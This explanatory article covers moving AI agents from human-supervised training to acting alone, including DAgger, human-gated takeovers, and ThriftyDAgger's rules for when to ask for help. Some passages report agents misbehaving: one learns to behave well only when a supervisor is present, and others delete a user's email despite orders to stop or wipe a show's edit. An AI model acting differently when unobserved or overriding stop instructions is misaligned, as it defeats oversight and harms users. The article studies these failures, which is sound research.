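# Moving an AI agent from human-supervised training to acting alone

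## What changes when the human is no longer consulted

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions, such as steering a car, moving a robot arm, editing files or sending email. Many agents start work under a person who answers their questions, approves their actions or takes over when they make mistakes. Later, the same agent may act with nobody to consult. The *handover* is the change from supervised work to acting alone.

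A supervised track record reflects the performance of both the agent and its supervisor. If a robot completed a thousand deliveries while a person watched over it, that is evidence that the two can do the work together, but it is often not enough to determine how much of the work the robot can do alone.

### Queries, interventions and feedback

A *policy* is the learned rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Mathematically, it is a function π from situations to actions, or a rule π(a|s) that gives the probability of action a in situation s. The *supervisor* is the person the agent can consult or be overruled by. Depending on the field, this person is also called the expert, mentor or parent.

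An agent makes a *query* when it asks the supervisor for a decision before acting. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), the agent observes the situation at each step, decides whether to ask, and then acts. It learns what the supervisor would have done only if it asks. The *query rate* is the share of decisions on which the agent asks.

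*Approval* is the narrowest kind of query, in which the agent proposes an action and waits for a yes or no. In an *intervention*, the supervisor corrects the agent or takes the controls without being asked. *Feedback after the fact* is a judgement on behaviour that has already happened, so it can change what the agent does later but cannot stop the action under review.

That difference in timing can matter a great deal. Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, trained agents to cross a gridworld, a small board of square cells, on which a step into water ended the attempt. Agents that received only feedback on recorded clips needed about 51 answers from the supervisor, and fell into the water about 47 times before they had learnt the best route. Agents that nearly always paused to ask in unfamiliar places needed about 49 answers and fell in less than once on average. The supervisor answered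 about as often in both cases. (Frye and Feige used a program with perfect judgement as the supervisor, so a real person would probably do worse with either method.)

Working systems mix these forms. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of language-model agents, describes three common patterns: a person approves each consequential action beforehand, a person reviews the results afterwards, or the agent runs freely but halts when a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. In robotics, the human teacher decides when to correct the robot in most current methods, according to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), though some robots use a learned component to determine when to call for help.

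No single number measures the degree of supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked approvals, interruptions and the agent's own questions separately in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Someone who looked only at approvals would miss this rise and conclude that experienced users had stopped supervising.

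*Unsupervised deployment* means operation in which no human is consulted before the agent acts. The term is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", which is training on data without labels. A deployment is still unsupervised if a person reads the logs the next morning or a second model checks every action first. Car makers use the word in a similar way. According to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, Tesla announced in September 2026 that its Robotaxi fleet had driven more than one million unsupervised miles, meaning miles without a safety monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab hits the road as Robotaxi fleet reaches 'one million miles'* puts the lead of its rival Waymo at 200 million miles.

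### An invented example: the hospital robot

In an invented example, a hospital robot carries medicines and linen from the stores to the wards. Each run takes 100 decisions, such as which corridor to use, whether to wait for a bed to pass, and whether to enter a lift with a patient inside. Over 1,000 runs, a supervisor walks behind the robot and corrects 200 of its 100,000 decisions, an error rate of 0.2%. Every delivery arrives, so the robot seems ready to work alone.

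Now the supervisor leaves and the error rate stays the same. The chance that one decision is right is 0.998, and the chance that all 100 in a run are right is 0.998^100, or about 0.82. The chance that a run contains at least one uncorrected error is therefore

1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 0.18.

About 18% of runs now contain an error that nobody corrects. To cut that share to 1%, the robot would have to make only one error in 10,000 decisions, a twentieth of its current rate of 0.2%. The share rises quickly as runs get longer. With 500 decisions per run, the current error rate would leave errors in 63% of runs.

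The calculation treats errors as independent and equally likely at every step. If errors cluster, say because one badly lit corridor causes most of them, fewer runs contain errors, but those runs contain several. The count of 200 is also an estimate, since the supervisor may have missed some errors and overruled some harmless choices.

Even 18% may be too low. In the supervised runs, an error lasted for only one decision, because the supervisor put the robot back on its route. Alone, the robot has to continue from wherever the error left it, perhaps the doorway of an isolation ward, and no supervised run contains a decision from there. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes the same mechanism in language agents, where the learned policy departs from the expert's, reaches situations absent from the training data, and makes errors that compound. Later errors in the same run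 don't raise the 18%, because that run has already gone wrong. But a robot that ends one run in the wrong place, or with a ward's medicines still on board, also starts the next run in an unfamiliar state, and then the share of bad runs rises too.

### Three ways a handover fails

**The agent reaches situations that the human used to prevent.** *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it meets in use. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a minimal example. An agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. An agent that has memorised its path walks into the lava. A handover causes this kind of shift even if the building, the staff and the deliveries stay the same. If the supervisor always turned the hospital robot back before it reached the emergency entrance,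 the robot will eventually arrive there without any practice at that entrance.

Testing an agent beforehand catches only some of its possible failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers design agents to work across many contexts without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every action sequence or failure in advance.

**The agent no longer asks for approval when it should.** Sometimes nobody is left to answer, and sometimes the person is still there but the agent stops asking. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told her email agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) reported that the set-up had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her own account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the much larger size of her real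 inbox triggered "compaction", a step in which the agent condenses its working record to save space, and the condensed record left out her instruction. The agent deleted her mail and continued despite several messages telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer. Nothing in the story suggests that the agent had also become worse at judging email.

An agent can also keep its rule for when to ask a human and still fail to ask when it should. Some agents ask when their internal signals indicate doubt. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, points out that these signals measure whether a behaviour looks familiar or reliable to the policy. A failure can look familiar too, in which case the agent makes the mistake without asking.

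**An agent can learn to behave well only when it is supervised.** Leike and colleagues call this the absent supervisor problem and compare it to diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. In their gridworld, the agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, so it benefits from taking a shortcut. The shortcut carries a 30-point penalty only when a supervisor is present, and the agent can see whether one is. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to take the long way when supervised and the shortcut when alone. An agent can learn this without ill will or any understanding of what a supervisor is, as long as its reward depends on being supervised and something in its surroundings reveals whether it is. A hospital robot could similarly learn to give way to patients only when it hears footsteps behind it.

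Frye and Feige tried a remedy on a similar board. They gave the agent no feedback for actions that the supervisor did not see, so the training never rewarded it for exploiting an absence. After 50 queries with the supervisor present, they took the supervisor away. In 100 trials the agent never used the shortcut. It behaved optimally in 96 of them and ran into a wall in the other four, because removing the supervisor had changed what it observed. The remedy is progress, since the remaining failures come from ordinary distribution shift and not from an agent that behaves well only when watched, but a 4% failure rate is high for so small a board.

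Distinguishing these failures matters because each needs a different fix. More practice at the emergency entrance won't help a robot that listens for footsteps, and a better rule for asking is of little use at night if nobody is on duty to answer.

How much an error matters depends on whether the agent can recover from it. A *catastrophe* is a harm that later good behaviour cannot repair. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards. They note that nearly all of learning theory assumes errors are recoverable, and so lets an agent try everything. They show why this assumption matters with a puzzle called "Heaven or Hell", in which one unknown action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can observe nothing beforehand that tells it which is which, and it cannot learn by trial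 and error because a wrong choice is permanent. A supervisor who already knew the answer could help, but the agent can no longer consult one after the handover.

In the hospital, leaving linen on the wrong floor is an error, while knocking down a patient may be a catastrophe. Both count equally toward the 18%. If one error in a hundred were catastrophic, the 200 errors in 1,000 unsupervised runs would include two catastrophes, and a hospital with 50 runs a day would have them within three weeks. Software agents can also make serious errors. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

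### Why people remove the human anyway

The obvious reason to stop supervising an agent is cost. A hospital that pays someone to follow a linen-delivery robot could have that person carry the linen instead. Supervision makes economic sense only if one person can oversee many agents, or if the agent rarely needs the person.

An agent also works faster when it doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. Mitchell and colleagues observe that software agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Consistent with this, Anthropic's usage data show some form of human involvement in 87% of the actions its models took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. The company attributes this partly to step-by-step approval becoming less practical as the number of steps grows. Highly complex tasks therefore get less supervision per step than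 simple ones, which is roughly the opposite of what a cautious designer would choose.

Reviewers who answer the same prompt all day stop reading it, which is called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that two AI companies have named it a core vulnerability. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turn prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session, and *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review agent-written code approve more of it and comment less as they gain experience. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, so the operator is least ready when most needed.

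People draw opposite conclusions from this. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to repair the oversight by adding deliberate points of friction, rotating reviewers and having them practice to maintain their skills. In August 2026, Anthropic instead made automatic review the default for most of its programming agent's users, so a model rather than the person approves or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives habitual clicking as a main reason, along with longer uninterrupted runs and about 25% more finished code changes among business users who adopted it. Anthropic sells the product and gains from longer runs, but its argument that removing a tired person who approves nearly everything loses little safety still deserves an answer. That argument covers routine actions but not the rare action that an alert person would have blocked, and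 Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A hospital that wants to send its robot out alone therefore needs to work out how the robot can ask less often but still ask at the decisions that led to the 200 corrections. It also needs to know how the robot's decisions will differ once nobody corrects its errors, and how to check the robot when it is alone, since the check itself may show the robot that somebody is watching.

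## Training the agent on the situations it will reach by itself

A common way to teach a robot is to record a person doing the job and train the robot to copy them. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines this method, *behaviour cloning*, as training a policy to reproduce the demonstrated action in each recorded situation. It can work well. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University. Its neural network, with one hidden layer of five units, learned to steer from camera images and drove a vehicle across North America.

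A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain almost no examples of getting back from the edge. A robot trained on those recordings needs such examples as soon as it makes a mistake with nobody there to put it back on course.

### How errors compound in a copied policy

Suppose a job takes T decisions, and each decision receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as one decision can be). Let e be the chance that a robot trained to copy the supervisor chooses differently from the supervisor, averaged over the situations the supervisor encounters when doing the job. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard result, from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, that the robot's total penalty over a run is at most T²e higher than the supervisor's.

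Until the robot makes its first error, it is in situations that the supervisor would also have reached, so e describes how often it errs there. Over T decisions, the chance of a first error is at most Te. After that error, the robot may be in situations the recordings never covered, where e no longer applies. In the worst case, it gets every remaining decision wrong, making up to T errors. Multiplying the chance Te by T errors gives T²e.

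The invented hospital robot makes 100 decisions per run, so T is 100. The supervisor's corrections kept it close to its normal route, so its 0.2% error rate is roughly e, the error rate in the supervisor's situations. The bound is then 100² × 0.002 = 20. On average, up to 20 decisions per unsupervised run could go wrong, compared with 0.2 when the supervisor walked behind the robot.

The average reaches 20 bad decisions per run only if all the errors fall on the first decision, so that a fifth of the runs go wrong immediately and never recover. If the errors are spread evenly over the run and the robot never recovers, the average is about 9.5, which is still almost fifty times the supervised figure.

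Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human player. The track floats in space, and the kart could fall off. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the laps were all very similar and showed little about how to recover from mistakes. They saw a related failure in *Super Mario Bros.*, where they trained a policy to copy a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The policy often got stuck right up against obstacles, where the demonstrations included no jumps.

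### DAgger: letting the learner choose the situations

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The robot goes wherever its own decisions take it, and the supervisor supplies the right answers for those places. The procedure is:

1. The supervisor does the job, and the robot trains on the recording.
2. The robot does the job with its current policy, possibly sharing control with the supervisor.
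3. The supervisor labels every situation from that run with the action they would have chosen, even if the robot did something else.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for many rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

In round i, the supervisor makes each decision with probability β_i, called the mixing weight, and otherwise the robot decides. The first round usually has β = 1, which makes it an ordinary demonstration. After that, β can shrink gradually, for example by half each round, or drop straight to zero.

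The argument for gradually reducing β, the planner's share of control, is that an early policy reaches situations that a better one would never visit. In the Mario experiment, stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 when β was halved each round, and 2,980 when it dropped straight to zero. Ross and colleagues suggest that the immediate drop produced too many examples of Mario stuck in the same spot. Reducing β by only a tenth each round kept the planner in control for longer and made learning much slower.

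The weight must eventually shrink towards zero, because even a little help changes where the robot goes. If the supervisor makes a random 1% of the decisions, only 0.99^100, or 37%, of 100-decision hospital runs contain no decision by the supervisor. If the supervisor makes 10% of them, only about one run in 38,000 does. At that setting, a hospital could collect data for years without recording a run in which the robot made every decision.

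DAgger worked much better than copying in the racing game. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

### The bound for DAgger, and when it stops helping

DAgger also improves the guarantee. Ross and colleagues prove that the total cost of the robot's run exceeds the supervisor's by at most uTe. Here e is the error rate in the situations that the robot itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost of a run if the supervisor makes all the later decisions.

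Their proof compares a series of imaginary runs. In the first, the supervisor makes all T decisions. In the next, the robot makes the first decision and the supervisor makes the rest. The robot then makes the first two, and so on until it makes them all. Each extra decision by the robot adds cost only if the robot disagrees with the supervisor, which happens with average probability e, and then it adds at most u. There are T such changes, so the total added cost is at most uTe. The proof counts the robot's later errors in later runs, so it counts each error only once, as the cost of recovering from it.

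For the hospital robot, the bound uTe is 0.2u. If the worst wrong turn takes three extra decisions to correct, u is 3 and the bound is 0.6, compared with 20 for copying.

This comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage because it uses e = 0.002 in both formulas. The situations a robot reaches by itself are more varied than the ones a supervisor visits, so the same error rate is harder to achieve in them. DAgger is guaranteed to find a policy that does nearly as well as the best available policy would have done on the collected situations, after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to T. But if the robot's camera cannot distinguish a patient from a laundry cart in dim light, even the best available policy will confuse the two.

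A bigger limitation is that u can be as large as T when one error ruins the rest of the run, which turns uTe back into T²e. With u = 100, the hospital robot's figure is back at 20. Falling off the track did the kart little harm because the game put it back in the centre. Luo and colleagues point out that physical robots have no equivalent, since restoring an earlier version of the software does not repair a damaged object. An injured patient also stays injured after the delivery ends, so even u = 100 understates the harm.

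DAgger also has a practical problem with catastrophic errors, because it learns about bad situations by letting the robot get into them. That is a reasonable way to teach a robot to leave the wrong corridor, but not to teach it what to do after knocking someone down. For catastrophes, the useful labels are those from just before the mistake.

### Two later revisions of the theory

The T² bound may be too high for long jobs. It treats e as fixed while T grows, but a longer job also gives more recorded decisions per demonstration. Suppose the hospital's runs double to 200 decisions. If e stays at 0.002, the bound rises from 20 to 80. But if the hospital records as many complete runs as before, the robot has twice as many decisions to learn from. If that halves e to 0.001, the bound only doubles, to 40.

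*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), by Dylan Foster and others, gives an analysis in which the total error from cloning can grow only in proportion to T, even without interaction with the supervisor, if one of the robot's possible policies matches the supervisor. This condition matters in practice because a human supervisor often sees and hears things that the robot's sensors miss, and then no policy based on those sensors can match the supervisor exactly.

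Work on continuous actions, such as steering angles, points the opposite way. The T² bound counts how often the robot's choice differs from the supervisor's, which makes sense for choices like left or right. But a steering angle will almost never match exactly, so the size of the difference matters instead. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, the error during execution can exceed the error on the supervisor's data by a factor exponential in T, even in a stable system, where the effects of a small disturbance die away quickly.

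Simchowitz and colleagues' result covers every method that learns only from the supervisor's data, so long as the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. A policy may avoid the problem if it is not smooth, if it chooses partly at random in a way that depends on the situation, if it uses more than the present situation, or if the supervisor's own runs are varied enough. They use these exceptions to explain why two popular designs work well in robotics. One is a policy that commits to a short sequence of actions at once, and the other is a "diffusion" policy, which generates actions from random noise.

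How much error copying the supervisor causes depends heavily on the job and the kind of policy, so errors don't always grow with the square of the run length. Practising in the situations the robot reaches by itself is still useful, because the supervisor's recordings may contain no example of what to do there.

### Letting the supervisor decide when to take over

DAgger is awkward for human supervisors. In step 3, a person may have to turn a steering wheel while the car follows the robot's policy instead. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this produces poor labels, because people rely on seeing the effect of what they do. Switching control between the person and the robot at random is not much better, because the controls seem to lag and the person may overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when they share control with an automatic system.

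In *human-gated DAgger*, the policy drives until a person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes over completely, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the policy. Only the person's actions during these takeovers go into the training data. The next section covers systems in which the agent itself decides when to call for a takeover.

Kelly and colleagues tested human-gated DAgger on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Each policy trained on 10,000 recorded human actions, then on up to five further rounds of about 2,000 each. In simulation, human-gated DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either cloning or ordinary DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the person's share of control shrank. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times, the DAgger policy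 once and the human-gated policy never. That test used only five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues treat the results as a reason for further testing. They warn that the method does not suit jobs where a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

Human-gated training still leaves the hospital robot unprepared for the emergency entrance. If the supervisor always stops it two metres away, it often practises turning back from there but never from one metre away. A more cautious supervisor makes training safer but leaves a larger area where the robot has never practised.

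### What a takeover hides

When a person takes over, nobody sees what the robot would have done next. Suppose the supervisor stops the hospital robot at the door of a lift with a patient inside. The robot might have been about to hit the patient or about to wait. The log records a correction either way, so it doesn't show how many of the 200 corrections were unnecessary. Developers can sometimes simulate what would have happened without the takeover, as a later section describes.

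Takeovers also obscure who deserves credit for a success. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where the robot tries actions and learns from rewards. Many such systems train a *critic*, a model that estimates how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation. If a robot grips a cup badly and a person takes over and places it correctly, the run still earns a reward. An ordinary critic credits some of that reward to the bad grip, because success followed it.

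*TORL-VLA* (2026) describes a robot with touch sensors in its fingertips and a second critic that avoids this mistake, called an *intervention-censored critic*. The system labels every action as the robot's or the person's and groups the actions into short blocks. When a block that is mostly the robot's comes just before a block that is mostly the person's, the critic stops passing later success back across that boundary and charges a penalty. The training target for each block is

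y = R − c·m + (1 − d)(1 − m)·γ^K·Q_next.

R is the reward during the block of K actions, and c is the penalty for causing a takeover. The marker m is 1 at a boundary where a person takes over and 0 elsewhere, and d is 1 if the run has ended. Q_next is the critic's estimate of the reward from the next block onwards, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

As an invented example, suppose the bad grip earns no immediate reward, the value estimate after the takeover is 0.9, the discount over the block is 0.95 and the penalty is 0.5. An ordinary critic would value the grip at 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, almost as good as success, while the censored critic would value it at −0.5. The robot still learns from the person's actions after the takeover by copying them.

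The robot had to place a coffee cup in a tight holder, close a latch and move an egg without breaking it. In 30 trials with no human help, the full system completed the whole sequence 28 times, compared with 12 for the general-purpose policy that *TORL-VLA* used as a baseline. It is less clear how much of this improvement is due to the censored critic. The robot succeeded in 26 to 28 of 30 trials on each part of the job when either the critic or the touch information was removed, compared with 29 or 30 for the full system. A difference of two to four trials in 30 could easily be partly luck, although the version with the critic also learned faster on the latch.

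The method assumes that a takeover reliably means the robot was about to fail, which *TORL-VLA* lists among its limitations. The system assigns credit for a success but cannot determine whether the takeover was necessary, so if a nervous supervisor took over unnecessarily, the critic would penalise good actions.

### Results on real robots in 2026

Corrections from people can greatly improve a robot in a few rounds. In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to do a task and another to repair the scene when something goes wrong, for example by standing a fallen tile upright. A separate vision-language model, which interprets images and text, monitors the robot and calls a person when neither policy can make progress.

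On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, a person took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth, not counting episodes that the operator discarded. The task policy completed one of the eight episodes in the first round and six of the seven in the fourth, so there was one it did not complete even in the round without takeovers. In a separate test of 20 trials, the policy trained on corrections drew the tile 17 times, or 18 times with the repair policy switched on. Across all four tasks, with 20 trials each, average success rose from 23.8% to 77.5% with the correction data and then to 87.5% with the repair policy, which left ten failures in 80 trials.

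People can correct a robot without taking over its controls. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets them guide it by drawing a path on its camera image, marking a target point or giving a rough direction. After two or three rounds of training on the guided runs, the average number of interventions across three tasks fell from 2.86 to 1.60, and the success rate rose by 15.5%. On a task of putting bread in a toaster, average interventions across three policies fell from 2.60 to 0.47, and the success rate rose by 21.3%.

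Human-gated DAgger keeps only the person's part of each run as training data. *Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared this with keeping each successful corrected run whole, including the parts the robot did itself. The robot had to fold a cardboard box and hang up a jacket, and the researchers collected 60 corrected runs per task in each of two rounds. With whole runs, average progress through the tasks rose from 6.82% to 50.68% after one round and 79.77% after two, in tests of 20 trials. With only the person's actions, it reached 69.77%.

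This is a little surprising, since the whole runs include the robot's actions just before each takeover, which *TORL-VLA* avoids rewarding. Most of what the robot did in those runs was probably fine, and the extra good examples outweighed the bad ones. But a successful run can still be a poor example. Zou and colleagues found that guided runs can contain jerky movements, repeated grasps and long detours. A robot trained on 20 successful runs chosen for their similarity to expert demonstrations did better on all three tasks than one trained on 20 successful runs chosen at random.

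The box and jacket experiments also show why one round of corrections is rarely enough. Each round let the robot get further through the task, where it failed in new ways for the person to correct. The researchers expect longer tasks to need more rounds. A hospital robot that keeps failing at the lift gets little practice in the wards beyond it, so one round of corrections could leave it almost untrained for the last part of its route.

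*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by far the largest of these studies, tried to reduce the need for corrections. It used up to 96 robots on five tasks, including folding clothes and packing a phone into its box, and tested each policy in 120 trials per task on two robots that had contributed no training data. Human-gated DAgger across many robots raised average success from 36.3% to 81.0%. The robots then practised without further demonstrations or corrections, while operators reset the scenes and marked each attempt as a success or failure. When an attempt failed, the system searched successful attempts for similar moments and trained more heavily on those. This practice raised average success to 97.3%.

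This second stage avoids the credit problem, because the robot performed every action in a successful attempt itself. But it needs a good starting policy and a lot of experience. With only eight robots, it made the policy worse on two of the tasks. Beyond a certain number of robots, the results of human-gated DAgger levelled off on two tasks and declined on a third, possibly because the operators could not watch so many robots closely enough. People also monitored safety throughout the 96-robot training run, so although the results show that robots can improve without human corrections, they provide little evidence that robots can improve with nobody present.

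### Why fewer takeovers are weak evidence of safety

Robotics papers often report a falling intervention rate as a sign of progress. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), the rate falls to zero as the robot learns each task. *BEE* (2026) reports the lowest intervention rate and the highest success rate among the methods it compares. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who trained a robot to fold clothes, suggest more modestly in *DeMaVLA* that the rate can show whether it is still worth collecting corrections. That seems right, because further supervised runs will produce few new corrections if the supervisor hardly ever steps in.

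Concluding that the supervisor can leave is a much bigger step. In the bound uTe, the intervention rate is at best an estimate of e. It doesn't measure u, how serious a mistake is, because a takeover near a patient and a takeover near a laundry cart both count as one. It is also an estimate only for the situations that the robot and supervisor reach together, and even occasional help changes which situations the robot reaches.

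The intervention rate also depends on the supervisor. Zou and colleagues had six first-time users guide a robot through the bread task five times each, using the same policy that experienced users had guided. The experienced users needed fewer interventions because they could anticipate failures and prevent them. A hospital's intervention rate could therefore fall because the supervisor became more skilled, even if the robot stayed the same. It could also fall because the supervisor stopped paying attention, as reviewers of software agents tend to do. In Recova, the rate also depends on the model that detects when help is needed, since a failure it misses may not lead to a takeover.

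The samples are also small. With no takeovers in seven episodes, the true takeover rate could still be as high as 35% at the usual 95% confidence level. To conclude with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of runs need a takeover, the hospital would need about 300 runs in a row without one. Even that would be weak evidence about catastrophes. If one unsupervised run in 500 would end in a catastrophe, as in the invented example, there is a 55% chance that none of the 300 would have.

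Trials without human help are better evidence because they measure the robot's own performance. *TORL-VLA* counted any human intervention in its final tests as a failure, even if the person could have rescued the task, and the fleet study tested its policies without human help on robots that were new to them. These trials are acceptable only because the worst likely outcome is a broken egg or a badly packed phone. A hospital cannot let a robot act alone just to count how often it injures patients, so when a decision could injure someone, the robot has to recognise the danger beforehand and stop or ask for help.

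## Setting the rule for when the agent asks

An agent that can consult a supervisor must decide before each action whether to ask. Let p be the probability that its chosen action is wrong, H the harm a wrong action would do, and c the loss from asking a question. If the supervisor always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when p × H is greater than c. In the invented hospital, a question might take half a minute of a nurse's time, and a wrong corridor might waste five minutes. The robot should then ask about a corridor only if it is more than 10% likely to be wrong. If the hospital treats hitting a patient in a lift as being as bad as losing 5,000 minutes, the robot should ask before entering whenever the chance of hitting a patient is above 0.01%.

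The hospital can choose H and c, but it cannot measure p directly. In human-gated training, the supervisor judges the danger by watching, which takes one person's full attention. A *robot-gated* system instead computes a warning signal at every step and calls the person when the signal crosses a threshold, so how well it works depends on how closely the signal tracks p.

### Three warning signals

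One signal is *disagreement within an ensemble*. The developer trains several policies for the same job, each on a different random sample of the supervisor's demonstrations. The policies tend to agree in situations that the demonstrations cover well, but may disagree elsewhere because the data doesn't constrain them. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calculates the variance of each part of the action across the policies and averages the results. If three policies choose speeds of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second, the variance is about 0.007. If they choose 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, it is about 0.43.

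*Novelty* measures how much the present situation differs from the training data. Hoque and colleagues measure it by ensemble disagreement, so those two signals are the same in their system. A system can also measure novelty directly from the robot's observations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses a detector called Deep-SVDD, which learns to map ordinary observations close to a single point. The further a new observation lands from that point, the more novel it is.

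A robot can also fail in a familiar place. Putting a ring over a peg needs precision every time, however often the robot has seen the peg. Hoque and colleagues therefore add an estimate of the *risk of task failure*:

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a).

Q is a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. In training, the target for Q is 1 if the robot is at the goal, and otherwise γ times the estimate for the next step, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. Because of the discount, Risk is not a plain probability. With γ = 0.99, a robot certain to succeed in 50 steps has a Q of about 0.61 and a Risk of 0.39. The estimate only has to separate risky situations from the rest. Because it is learned, though, it is unreliable in situations unlike its training data, so high novelty triggers a call whatever the risk estimate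 is.

Some systems estimate whether the robot can still recover. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier to detect irreversible states, such as an object lying out of the robot's reach. Every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too, so a binary search can find where the change happened, and a person has to label only about ten states in a run of 1,000. On simulated object-handling tasks, the method needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. But the robot doesn't call for help until it is stuck. It also learns from the classifier to avoid irreversible states, though, as with DAgger, only after it has entered some of them.

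### ThriftyDAgger: asking within a budget

ThriftyDAgger combines novelty and risk in a loop:

1. The robot learns to copy demonstrations and then does some runs alone, which provide the data for the risk estimate and the thresholds.
2. While the robot is in control, the system calculates novelty and risk at each step. If either is above its threshold, a person takes over.
3. The robot gets control back when its proposed action is close to the person's action and its risk is below a second, lower threshold.
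4. After each run, the policy retrains on the person's actions, and the risk estimate retrains on everyone's.

The system sets the thresholds for taking over from the share of steps at which the supervisor is willing to receive a call. If that share is 1%, the system sets the novelty threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited lie above it, and sets the risk threshold the same way. Because each signal has its own 1%, calls can approach 2% of steps in total. In one experiment, novelty triggered a call at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

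This limits the supervisor's workload but not harm, because the calculation gives the same threshold whether the top 1% of states includes all the dangerous ones or only a few.

The threshold for returning control is stricter because every switch costs time. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

B = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of interventions per run, L is the time lost in switching, and I is the number of actions per intervention. If switching costs 20 steps, four interventions of five actions each cost 4 × (20 + 5) = 100 steps, while one intervention of 20 actions costs 40. With a single threshold, a robot that got control back just below it could easily call again a moment later. ThriftyDAgger sets the lower risk threshold at the median of the states visited so far, so the person normally stays in control until the robot is well clear of the difficulty.

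Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. They compared it with human-gated training and with two earlier robot-gated methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, which estimate how far the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's.

| Method | Success alone | Success with help available |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 24 of 100 | not tested |
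| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| Human-gated | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

Both signals clearly contribute. The comparison with human-gated training is harder to interpret. ThriftyDAgger's longer interventions gave it about 44 human actions per successful training run, compared with 20 for human-gated training, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data.

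In a second experiment, ten people each looked after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the players found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs with LazyDAgger. A real surgical robot also had to route a cable around pegs. It succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts after training with ThriftyDAgger and in 10 after human-gated training, but this difference is too small to mean much.

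For a handover, the most important comparison is between the table's two columns. With a good rule for asking, the same trained robot succeeded every time when a person was on call and failed 27% of the time when no one was.

### Conformal prediction: asking when several actions are plausible

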